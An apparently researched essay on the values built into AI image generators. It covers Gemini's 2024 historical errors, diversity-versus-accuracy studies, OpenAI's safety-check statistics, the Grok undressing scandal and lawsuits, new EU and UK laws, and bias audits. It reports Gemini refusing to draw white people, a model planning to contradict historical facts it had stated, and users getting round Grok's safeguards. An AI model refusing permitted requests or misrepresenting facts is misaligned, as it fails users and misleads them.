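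Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* defended the aim of showing a varied set of people. A chatbot often doesn't know who is asking or what sort of people they expect to see, so variety makes it more likely that one of the pictures will suit them. Platformer considered the refusal to draw white people a bug, not a policy. Google said the same, though it had an interest in doing so. OpenAI's experience gives this view some independent support. According to Ars Technica, the company had refined its instructions over time until they produced diversity while mostly avoiding Google's problem.

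Those refined instructions also had gaps. In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people", and a language model changed this to "a diverse group". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed any such diversity. When they left out "a group of", the revised prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it. Twenty pictures of "a successful person" all showed young men who appeared to be white. A range of people would have suited these requests, but OpenAI's generator was failing to provide it. Only weeks earlier, Google's generator had imposed a range on requests that didn't suit one.

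These explanations are compatible, because a company can choose a value for partly political reasons, build it in hurriedly and fail to test it. Careless testing is the best supported explanation, and a wish to falsify history is the least supported.

### Does asking for diversity make historical pictures less accurate?

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the conflict directly in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They could not test Gemini because of the pause, so they used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

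The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list historical events and groups of people who took part. The model then used Wikipedia passages to record which races or genders were present in each group. This gave 756 test items, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93% correct.

For each item, the researchers asked for a picture of "the representative people" in the group. They then repeated the request in two versions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added "if all individuals can be" a member of the group irrespective of skin colour or race. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories.

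One score, here called agreement, is the share of the seven categories on which the picture and the record match, whether the category is present in both or absent from both. Another, here called excess, counts how many more categories the picture contains than the record:

excess = (categories in the picture − categories in the record) / 7

Suppose everyone at an event was white, but the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces. The picture and the record match on five of the seven categories, so agreement is 5/7, or 71%. The picture shows three groups and the record has one, so the excess is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

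These are the average results for race with DALL·E 3:

| Request | Agreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| "If all individuals can be ..." | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% |

Each instruction lowered agreement by about eight percentage points. In Stable Diffusion, agreement fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other. Across the race items, the instructions made DALL·E 3's pictures more diverse in 54.7% of cases. In 63.8% of those cases, or about 35% of the total, the pictures also became less accurate.

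DALL·E 3 was already inaccurate without the added instruction, possibly in part because OpenAI's own revision step was adding requests for varied people. If so, diversity instructions reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, but the race results are a better guide. The 182% figure averages increases of 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender, where the starting level was only 5%. One of the two gender results for DALL·E 3 also matches a Stable Diffusion result to the second decimal on all four of the paper's measures, which looks like a copying error.

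Wan and colleagues also tried to remove the conflict. Telling a language model to think step by step before writing the prompt only brought agreement back to about its original level. In some cases the model's output correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, then included a plan to change that to follow the diversity instruction. Looking up the event in Wikipedia and having the language model add the facts to the prompt worked better. This raised agreement above its original level, even with the diversity instruction still in place.

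This supports Mitchell's diagnosis, because the same instruction did less damage once the system had information about the particular request. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the same kind of Wikipedia search to write the answer key. Even when the system had the facts, its pictures did not match the record on about 30% of the categories.

### Historical errors without a diversity instruction

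Removing instructions to diversify would not make an image model's pictures of the past reliable. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) tested three open-weight models (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell) without asking for diversity. The prompts had the form "A person listening to music in the 18th century" and combined 100 activities with ten periods, from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first. Each model generated ten pictures per combination, for a total of 30,000 across the three models.

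A language model listed objects that would be out of place in each scene, and three image-reading models voted on whether the pictures contained them. They found headphones in the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with suspected anachronisms in 20% of its nineteenth-century pictures and 25% of those set in the 1930s. Human judges agreed with the automatic method 75% of the time, so these rates are approximate.

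The models also associated each period with a particular style. SDXL drew 93% of its seventeenth-century scenes as engravings, and 82% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1910s were black and white. Asking SDXL for photographic realism often did not change the style.

The results for race and sex are weaker. No historical statistics exist for most of these scenes, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the pictures with GPT-4o's estimates of what was plausible. They could check those estimates against real data only for sex and continent, in three areas of life and from the nineteenth century onwards. The prompts also name no country, so the correct racial mix is unclear. By this rough standard, all three models generally showed too many white people, except in activities such as farming and religion. FLUX.1 showed too many men even in scenes of cooking, but too many women in scenes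 of education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Google now encourages some requests for historical images. In December 2025, it opened Gemini's image generation to school-age users of its Workspace accounts. Its announcement, *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025), suggested that a student might ask for "a picture of a public square in ancient Rome".

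*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated pictures of people with US census figures, using prompts that mentioned a surname, a place or an occupation. Google's Imagen-4 Fast showed far too many white people, and too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Critics accused Gemini of the opposite in 2024, although Imagen-4 Fast is an image model and the Gemini app may handle requests differently. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and GPT-Image-1.5, on scenes of emergencies. Most of the people in danger and most of the nearest bystanders were men. Neither study tested historical scenes, so it remains unclear how often current products still get historical people wrong.

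## What limits do developers set on users' pictures?

Developers intend most of their image generators' refusals, although Google called Gemini's refusals to draw white people a mistake. Developers write a content policy that lists the kinds of picture their generator should not produce, and they build checks that apply the policy to every request.

### From a written rule to a blocked picture

A rule such as "no compromising pictures of real people" is hard to automate because the system must determine whether the person is real and what counts as compromising. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the language model that checks requests and the monitoring model that inspects pictures make these decisions, according to OpenAI's system card of September 2026. OpenAI trained the monitoring model to reason about the company's policies and the user's intent.

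When users edit existing photographs, OpenAI also examines the uploaded picture and the prompt together. For example, a user might upload a picture of a colleague at the beach and type "the same, without the towel". The photograph breaks no rule, and the words alone could refer to an empty deckchair, but together they might be a request to undress someone.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, shows how much each check contributes. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and by consensus found that 685 broke the rules. The check on finished pictures would have caught 598 of them. The check on prompts would have caught 529, including 60 that the picture check missed. Together they would have stopped 658, leaving 27.

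Those 27 pictures are 3.9% of the violations but only 0.9% of all the pictures, so OpenAI could also report that 99.1% of the results were safe. The 3.9% is a better guide to how well the checks work, because the 99.1% also counts pictures that never broke a rule.

A generator can also respond to a forbidden request by drawing something else. OpenAI trained the "thinking mode" of Images 2.0 to turn such requests into acceptable ones, and 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The checks then caught a smaller share of the violations in thinking mode (87.5%) than in standard mode (96.1%), perhaps because the obvious cases were already gone.

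### What a test on hostile prompts can measure

OpenAI ran a similar test on Images 2.5, which has two image models, Sunburst and Flare. These are the results for Sunburst:

| Policy area | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
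| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other (such as religious figures) | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

A test like this is useful for comparing versions on the same prompts. Images 2.0 showed a violating picture for 1.64% of them. OpenAI found that neither the drop to 1.09% nor any other difference in this column was statistically significant. In the sexual category, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. Those percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean a drop from four pictures to one.

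The zero for extremism is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures in that row are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. A generator that failed 7% of the time would still pass all 39 in about one test out of 17.

The test can't show how many forbidden pictures reach users in practice, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often people send such prompts. OpenAI has said its generator makes 4 billion pictures a week. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, there would be 400,000 such requests a week, and a failure rate of 1.09% would let through about 4,400 violating pictures. If it were one in a million, about 44 would get through. The test also uses a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't account for real users adapting when a prompt fails.

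OpenAI also did not measure how often its checks stop harmless requests, so a generator that refused everything would score a perfect zero in the last column. Above all, the scores measure only how well the generator follows OpenAI's own policy, not whether that policy is sensible.

### Rules that people disagree about

Hardly anyone defends sexual pictures of children, and the law forbids them in most countries. Several other rules take sides in live disputes.

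A realistic picture of a minister taking a bribe, for example, could be satire or forged evidence. OpenAI warns that Images 2.5 is realistic enough to make political deepfakes (fake pictures of real people or events) more convincing, which is a reason for strict limits. But satirists have long drawn politicians doing things they never did, and a joke may work better when it looks real. OpenAI's test prompts on politics usually led to an acceptable picture, so the company does not block the subject entirely.

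Limits on religious images are even harder to set. Many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, while many Christians hang pictures of Jesus on their walls. Mocking either is legal in some countries and a crime in others. The "other" row in the table covers religious figures, religious satire, fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, and attempts to trick the checks. OpenAI gives a single figure for the whole row, so outsiders can't tell whether the blocked 23.9% were mostly fabricated depictions or mostly satire.

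Standards for nudity differ between countries too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote in January 2026 that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films. He called this the "de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere with local law. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the post. This policy takes its default from American films and adjusts for other cultures' norms only where those are written into law.

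### OpenAI's loosening in March 2025

OpenAI relaxed several of its limits when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, explained in the blog post *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm.

Jang gave three reasons. Users think of good uses that staff do not foresee, so "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Companies also tend to weigh small everyday benefits, such as a joke between friends, against the worst misuse they can imagine, which always outweighs them. And nobody sees the loss when a tool refuses a request, because the picture that would have helped someone is never made.

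These were the main decisions:

- *Public figures.* OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection. It let anyone whom its models can depict put themselves on an opt-out list.
- *Edits that might offend.* The earlier model refused requests such as "make this person heavier" or "make this person's eyes look more Asian". Jang argued that the refusals implied that there was something wrong with being heavy or looking Asian.
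- *Hate symbols.* A ban on swastikas would also block educational pictures, so OpenAI allowed some uses and worked on ways to detect harmful ones.
- *Minors.* OpenAI kept stronger protections for people under 18.

The point about edits is sound, because a refusal can express a value that nobody at the company holds. But the same edit can be a harmless change to a self-portrait or a way to mock a classmate, and a generator that allows the first will often allow the second. Similarly, a picture of a Berlin street in 1938 with a swastika could illustrate a textbook or decorate a neo-Nazi channel, and that difference arises only after the picture is generated.

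An opt-out list also puts the burden on the person depicted, who has to know that the generator can draw them and that the list exists. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for people who are not public figures. The burden seems worse for them, since they have no press office to watch for fakes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competition and politics also played a part. xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on pictures, and American technology companies were under pressure to be "less woke". The timing is consistent with this, but The Decoder offers no inside evidence, and Jang's reasons could be sound even if the company also had commercial ones. A more basic problem is that OpenAI's staff still have to decide what counts as "real-world harm". They set a firm rule on minors without waiting to see what users would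 do.

### Two permissive approaches

xAI's stated rules overlap with OpenAI's. In a statement that Popular AI reports, the safety team of X, Musk's social network, said that both services ban sexualised pictures of children, as well as explicit pictures of real people who have not agreed to them. The companies differ more in how they treat doubtful requests. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a lawsuit by the state of Virginia on the instructions that xAI published for Grok. They told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

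Assuming good intent is close to what Jang recommended and is probably correct for most requests. It is risky for the few where a wrong guess does severe damage, and Jang made an exception for those. OpenAI chose to refuse some innocent pictures of young people in order to avoid producing abusive ones. The instructions quoted in the lawsuit lean toward allowing pictures of young people, at the risk of producing abusive ones.

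Google's Imagen 4 refused none of the everyday requests that Urman and colleagues sent through its programming interface, while OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused most of those about politics in China. The study tested behaviour, not written policy, and included no requests for sexual or abusive pictures. A company can be permissive about politics and strict about nudity, so permissiveness is not a single scale.

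### How Grok came to undress people

Grok is available inside X, and in December 2025 its image generation and editing reached all users, according to the Virginia lawsuit. Anyone could take a photograph from a stranger's post, ask Grok to change the person's clothes, and share the result on X.

AI Forensics, a research group, studied pictures from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these were people presenting as women. The sample covers one holiday week, and the percentages describe pictures on X rather than everything that Grok drew. Grok also produced child sexual abuse images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts their number at 23,000 or more.

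xAI changed the rules in stages. It first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, which, in the words of Virginia's complaint, "simply made that generation profitable". By the morning of 15 January, X had announced that it had acted to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted gaps in this second change. It reportedly applied to Grok's public replies on X but not to the separate Grok assistant, and it relied partly on blocking by country. Reports that morning suggested that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear pictures of real people. Virginia alleges that the standalone app and website went on producing sexualised images without consent, and that users openly traded prompts that got round the limits.

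X and its critics disagree about whether this was an accident or a choice. X's safety team says people deliberately evaded its safeguards. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and points to a "spicy mode" that the company marketed for nudity. According to the complaint, most major developers had designed their products so that they could not make sexualised images at all. Citing internal documents, Vergnolle adds that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

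No court has ruled on these allegations. The marketing and published instructions are good evidence that xAI wanted a generator with few limits on sexual content, but much weaker evidence that it wanted pictures of real people undressed against their will, which its stated rules prohibit. In van de Poel's terms, consent may have been an intended value, but Grok did not embody it in January 2026, because users could override it with ordinary requests.

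### Where the cases stand

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's changes but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the Online Safety Act let Ofcom investigate X for the spread of the pictures, but that a gap in Ofcom's powers left out xAI, which made the generator. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, still listed the case as open.

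The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment.

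In the United States, California's attorney general gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the images, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images describes a request from a large group of other attorneys general that every X user be able to control whether Grok may edit their content. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexual deepfakes of herself, Delouya and Gold report in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*.

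Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law. Both say the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the generator with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court accepts that claim, weak limits could be illegal there even when a company is honest about them. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total depends heavily on what the courts count as one violation.

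### New laws on intimate images

A new prohibition in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the text and the maximum fine, which is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

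Read literally, the prohibition might cover any generator that someone could trick into making such a picture. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes a more workable test, under which providers must include adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The scope of the words "intimate parts" is also unclear, so the ban may not cover some of the many Grok pictures that showed women in swimwear or underwear.

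Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, has barely begun. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

Britain has made it an offence to make or supply such tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offences. British and American rules also require platforms to remove intimate fakes within 48 hours. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) object that removal comes after the harm and usually depends on the victim finding the picture. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes. Of these,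 46 were women, or one in six women members, but only eight members, all women, appeared in fake images that were online at the time. The count of 50 also includes members whose names or portraits appeared beside a link to a nudification tool, and members linked to traces of material that may be gone or may never have existed.

### DignifAI and covering people up

In early 2024, DignifAI used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, to add clothing to women in photographs. According to Di Cara and Woodgate, the edits removed tattoos, lengthened hair and covered arms to the elbow or wrist. Some also lightened skin, narrowed waists and added cleavage. Later posts showed men edited in similar ways, with piercings and unusual hairstyles removed. DignifAI said it wanted to "bring decency back into the world" and to show that a "degenerate lifestyle" leads nowhere.

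It is unclear whether DignifAI was a product or a loose campaign. Di Cara and Woodgate call it a tool and refer to its owners, who posted examples on X, but its stated aims, which included "psychological warfare", are those of a campaign. When Rolling Stone asked about one doctored picture, DignifAI denied that its platform had made it. The denial may have been evasive, or other people may have been making similar edits. With an open-weight model, these could both be true, because anyone can copy the idea without an account or permission.

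Either way, the people behind DignifAI added a value that Stable Diffusion's developers had not chosen. On van de Poel's account, altering a model for a new purpose is a redesign, and the altered system can embody values of its own. It is less clear how well DignifAI embodied modesty, since it enlarged some of the breasts it was meant to cover. Its operators may have wanted that, and the base model may also have contributed, because its training pictures were selected partly by beauty scores. An adapted model keeps many of its old defaults along with the new value.

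Covering a woman's body, as DignifAI's pictures did, is less severe than exposing it, as Grok's users did. She would probably rather find a picture of herself in a long dress than one of herself naked. But in both cases a stranger takes a photograph in which somebody chose how to appear, replaces that choice, and publishes the result. DignifAI's pictures also came with a judgement, since the point was that the original woman had been undignified. People who cover a tattoo in their own photograph before sending it to an employer make the same kind of edit, and nobody objects. Members of the Data Ethics Club, whose discussion Di Cara and Woodgate report, concluded that the explicit consent of everyone involved makes such edits acceptable, and they applied this equally to people who generate nudes of themselves.

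But consent can't be the only test. A cartoonist who draws a president as a clown has no permission either, and most people in democracies would want to protect the cartoon. One way to keep both judgements is to ask what the picture is about. The cartoonist is commenting on how the president uses public power, whereas Grok's users and DignifAI treated a person's body as something to correct or enjoy. The line will sometimes be hard to draw, for instance when a satirist depicts a ruler naked.

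Current rules differ on consent. With its opt-out list, OpenAI assumes people consent until they object. The attorneys general asked for a setting that each X user controls. The EU requires explicit consent beforehand, but only for intimate and sexual pictures, so its ban would not cover a picture edited to add a cardigan.

### Who is responsible for an altered picture?

In July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company was then also defending itself against people who blamed it.

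Both claims can be right, because holding users responsible does not make the developer less responsible. The user picks the victim, writes the request and may publish the result, while the developer decides whether the request works. Some users did evade Grok's safeguards, but that does not settle whether the safeguards were reasonable. If Virginia is correct that most rivals had stronger ones, xAI could presumably have had them too, though they would have blocked some harmless pictures.

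A company that runs its generator on its own computers has the most control, because it handles every request, can see what people ask for, and can change an instruction the same day. By January xAI also knew what was happening, and van de Poel's duty to design against a recurring harm applies most clearly to a developer with both knowledge and control. The plaintiff in one proposed class action claims that xAI further trained Grok on abusive pictures Grok had produced for users, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

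The developer of an open-weight model loses most of this control at release. Checks on prompts and finished pictures are separate software that users can leave out. Choices about training data last longer, because a model trained on few pictures of naked bodies draws them badly, although a determined person can retrain it. It therefore seems fair to hold the developer responsible for what it put into the model and for misuse it could foresee at release, but not for every value others add later. Responsibility for an added value falls first on those who added it, as DignifAI's operators did, and on anyone who then uses the altered model on a stranger's photograph.

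That division works badly when the people who altered the model are anonymous or abroad. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and want to place duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. None of these businesses chose the values in the pictures, but a nudification site needs them to find customers and take payment. They have no such power over someone who runs an altered model at home and never sells anything.

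## Which values do pictures show when the request names none?

Most requests break no rule, so the generator draws them and fills in whatever the words leave out. In 2023 two research teams published large counts of these details. As Gupta and Brown recount in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 drew workers to fit old stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, in Hugging Face's Stable Bias project, tested 150 occupations and got pictures of mostly men and mostly white people. Newer audits repeat these counts on later models, and some also measure how attractive the people are, how they live and how they treat each other.

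Gupta and Brown compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 pictures. Face-analysis software classified 76.4% of the people as men. Women make up 48% of American scientists in official statistics, but no version showed women in more than 18% of its pictures of scientists. In three of the four versions, 76% to 83% of teachers were men, although about three quarters of American schoolteachers are women. Newer versions did not always show a smaller overall share of men, which was 77% in the two oldest, 81% in SDXL and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

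Results like these depend on the statistics an auditor uses for comparison. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit with English and German prompts, compared several models with German labour figures and found no added gender bias, but it found mostly white faces in both languages. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted two commercial models with "a person" and three similar phrases. Software classed the people in more than 96% of the 3,200 pictures as white, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image tended to draw women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 tended to draw men. The figure for race is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated aim of showing a relevant range of people, though Balestri tested the programming interface and not ChatGPT.

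### Faces more attractive than real ones

Beauty is one value that AI-generated pictures show even when the prompt doesn't call for it. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with prompts that combined a racial, ethnic or national category, a word for sex and an occupation, but never mentioned looks. The researchers then asked 550 American adults to rate some of the faces for beauty, mixed with photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

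The researchers used software that predicts human ratings to score all 51,300 generated faces. It scored 37% of the faces from prompts for women above the median professional fashion model. Its scores also suggested that newer image models produce more ordinary faces. Between two versions of OpenAI's model, the gap between generated and photographed faces fell from 1.15 to 0.65 standard deviations. In the human ratings, OpenAI's gap fell much less, from 2.06 to 1.81 points, and Midjourney's grew, although the software measured a decline. Auditors using only the software would have reported progress that people did not notice.

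Faces generated from prompts for white people scored highest for attractiveness on average, and those from prompts for Nigerians scored lowest on all three software measures. The software could be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied it to photographs. On one measure, white people scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black people in photographs and 0.61 above them in generated pictures. The gap was also wider in generated pictures on the other two measures. A constant bias in the software can't explain why the gap was wider in generated pictures.

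The comparison does not identify the cause, because versions differ in training data, filtering and tuning at once. The reward models that favour attractive faces are one likely contributor.

### What does a successful person look like?

Sex, skin colour and looks are fairly easy to count, but the kind of life a picture presents as successful, caring or free is harder. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with 70 values in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*. Most of the values came from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory groups human values under ten headings such as achievement, hedonism and benevolence.

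For each value, the researchers wrote one prompt for a person who has it and one for a person who lacks it, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Four models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) each generated 50 pictures for each of the 140 prompts, 28,000 in total. These prompts name a value but don't specify what a life with that value looks like.

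The analysis had three steps:

1. An AI model that can read images described the people in each picture, their clothes, the objects, the place and the activity.
2. Software grouped similar descriptions into 121 recurring scenes, such as a man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office.
3. A language model gave each scene a name and a broader label. The labels came to 56 situations, such as "office work".

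To measure how varied a model's pictures were, the researchers used the *effective number* of scenes:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of pictures that fall into one scene. Suppose a model draws 50 pictures for a prompt, and they split into groups of 40, 5 and 5. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the effective number is

1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1 / 0.66 ≈ 1.5

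The set includes three scenes, but it scores only about 1.5 for variety. Three equally common scenes would score 3, and 50 pictures of 50 different scenes would score 50.

For the prompts that affirmed a value, the average was 4.7 scenes and 3.5 situations. The difference between these two numbers means that some of the variety came from changing the person while repeating the situation. Achievement was the narrowest heading, with 2.3 situations, and all 50 of FLUX.2's successful people fell into a single scene. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the most varied model. Several patterns stood out:

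- *Success.* About 62% of the pictures showed a man in a suit at an office desk.
- *Pleasure.* Three scenes made up 57.8% of the pictures. They showed a woman in swimwear on a beach, a woman lounging in a silk robe with wine, and a woman drinking a cocktail by the sea. Cheaper pleasures such as dancing or sport were largely missing.
- *Company.* In 89% of the pictures, the person was alone. Even under benevolence, which covers values such as loyalty and helpfulness, the figure was 62.8%. Care was an exception, since 92.2% of its pictures showed at least two people.
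- *Work.* Only 1.7% of the pictures showed the clothes or tools of a trade or service, such as scrubs or an apron. Many of those were painters at easels or uniformed men with rifles. The researchers put office workers in suits in a separate "formal" category, so manual and service work was missing, but not work in general.
- *Age.* Adults who were not elderly accounted for 91.4% of the pictures. Old people appeared mainly for wisdom, humility and respect for tradition, and children almost never appeared on their own.

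Prompts for people who lack a value produced more men (84.8%, compared with 60.6%) and showed people alone even more often. A typical "uncaring person" was a man standing in a ruined city street. About a fifth of the pictures of unsuccessful people contained signs of severe hardship, such as torn clothes or rubble, although most people who fail at something don't live in such conditions.

### Are people's ideas more varied?

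The models' pictures show a narrower range of situations than people associate with the same values. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared the pictures with an earlier survey in which 441 people in Britain and India described typical situations where a particular value was important to them. The two studies had 21 values in common. In samples of 50 answers, the effective number of situations averaged 15.2, compared with 3.5 for the models. For success, people's answers included athletic training, exams and career advancement, and no situation accounted for more than about 12% of them, whereas office work accounted for 70% of the models' pictures.

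The ratio of 15.2 to 3.5 probably exaggerates the gap, because the two tasks were quite different. The survey asked each participant for several situations per value, which invites variety, while the image prompt asked for one person. Fifty survey answers also come from many people with different lives. If each of them had drawn one successful person, many might have drawn someone in a suit. The direction of the gap is more believable, because the models' average was lower for all 21 values.

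The word "person" in the prompts might also have encouraged solitary figures. To check this, the researchers tried "a group of successful people" and "an image representing success". With the second wording, which mentions nobody, the share of pictures showing one person fell from 90.4% to 78.4%. The places, activities and signs of social status changed little under either wording. The word "person" therefore explains a small share of the solitary figures and almost none of the office and beach settings.

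### Can the pictures be made more varied?

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also tried to broaden the pictures without asking users to change their prompts. For the 20 values with the narrowest results, they gave a language model a list of what the pictures lacked, such as homes or groups, and it wrote 20 new scenes for each value. One scene for success was "a group of people of different ages celebrating at home".

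They fed these scenes to the image models in two ways. One added the scene to the text of the prompt. The other left the text alone and altered the list of numbers into which the model converts it, for only the early steps of drawing, when the layout takes shape. Each final set had 40 steered pictures and 10 ordinary ones:

| Model | Effective number before | Scene added to the prompt | Numbers altered |
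|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 3.30 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.48 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.64 | 17.3 | 22.2 |

The experiment's design made these large increases likely. If a model drew two pictures of each of the 20 requested scenes, and its 10 ordinary pictures were as varied as FLUX.2's usually are, the effective number would be about 23. The experiment mainly shows that the models drew other versions of success when given descriptions of them. Their narrow pictures are a default that a developer could change, not a limit on what the models can draw.

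The two methods had slightly different effects. When FLUX.2 received the scene as text, its pictures of achievement and power more often kept their formal, elite settings, even when the scene was set at home. An aesthetic predictor gave FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image nearly the same scores as before, but Stable Diffusion 3.5's score fell from 5.41 to about 4.1. The drop could mean that its pictures were worse, or just less conventional.

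### Classrooms, families and bosses

Lyu and colleagues' prompts are closer to ordinary requests because they describe a situation, such as a teacher and students in a classroom, without naming a value. After screening their collection, the researchers used 960 scenarios to test three commercial systems (GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash) and three with open weights (HiDream-O1, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4).

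They sorted the results by the six cultural dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Each dimension runs between two opposite orientations. *Power distance*, for example, runs from treating unequal authority as proper to treating people as equals. In the classroom, raised hands suggest unequal authority, and a listening teacher suggests equality.

To judge a picture, three AI models first list visible evidence for each orientation. Three AI judges then check whether the evidence is really in the picture and supports the orientation. A picture counts as supporting an orientation if at least two judges agree, and it can support one side, both or neither. The score for a dimension is

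S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

Suppose 60 pictures support only orientation A, 20 support only B and 20 support both. The score is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. It excludes pictures that support neither orientation. A score of 1 means every counted picture supports only A, and −1 means every one supports only B.

These are the scores for English and Chinese prompts combined:

| Dimension | Positive scores mean | Negative scores mean | Commercial systems | Open-weight systems |
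|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Accepting unequal authority | Equal standing | −0.79 to −0.70 | −0.72 to −0.60 |
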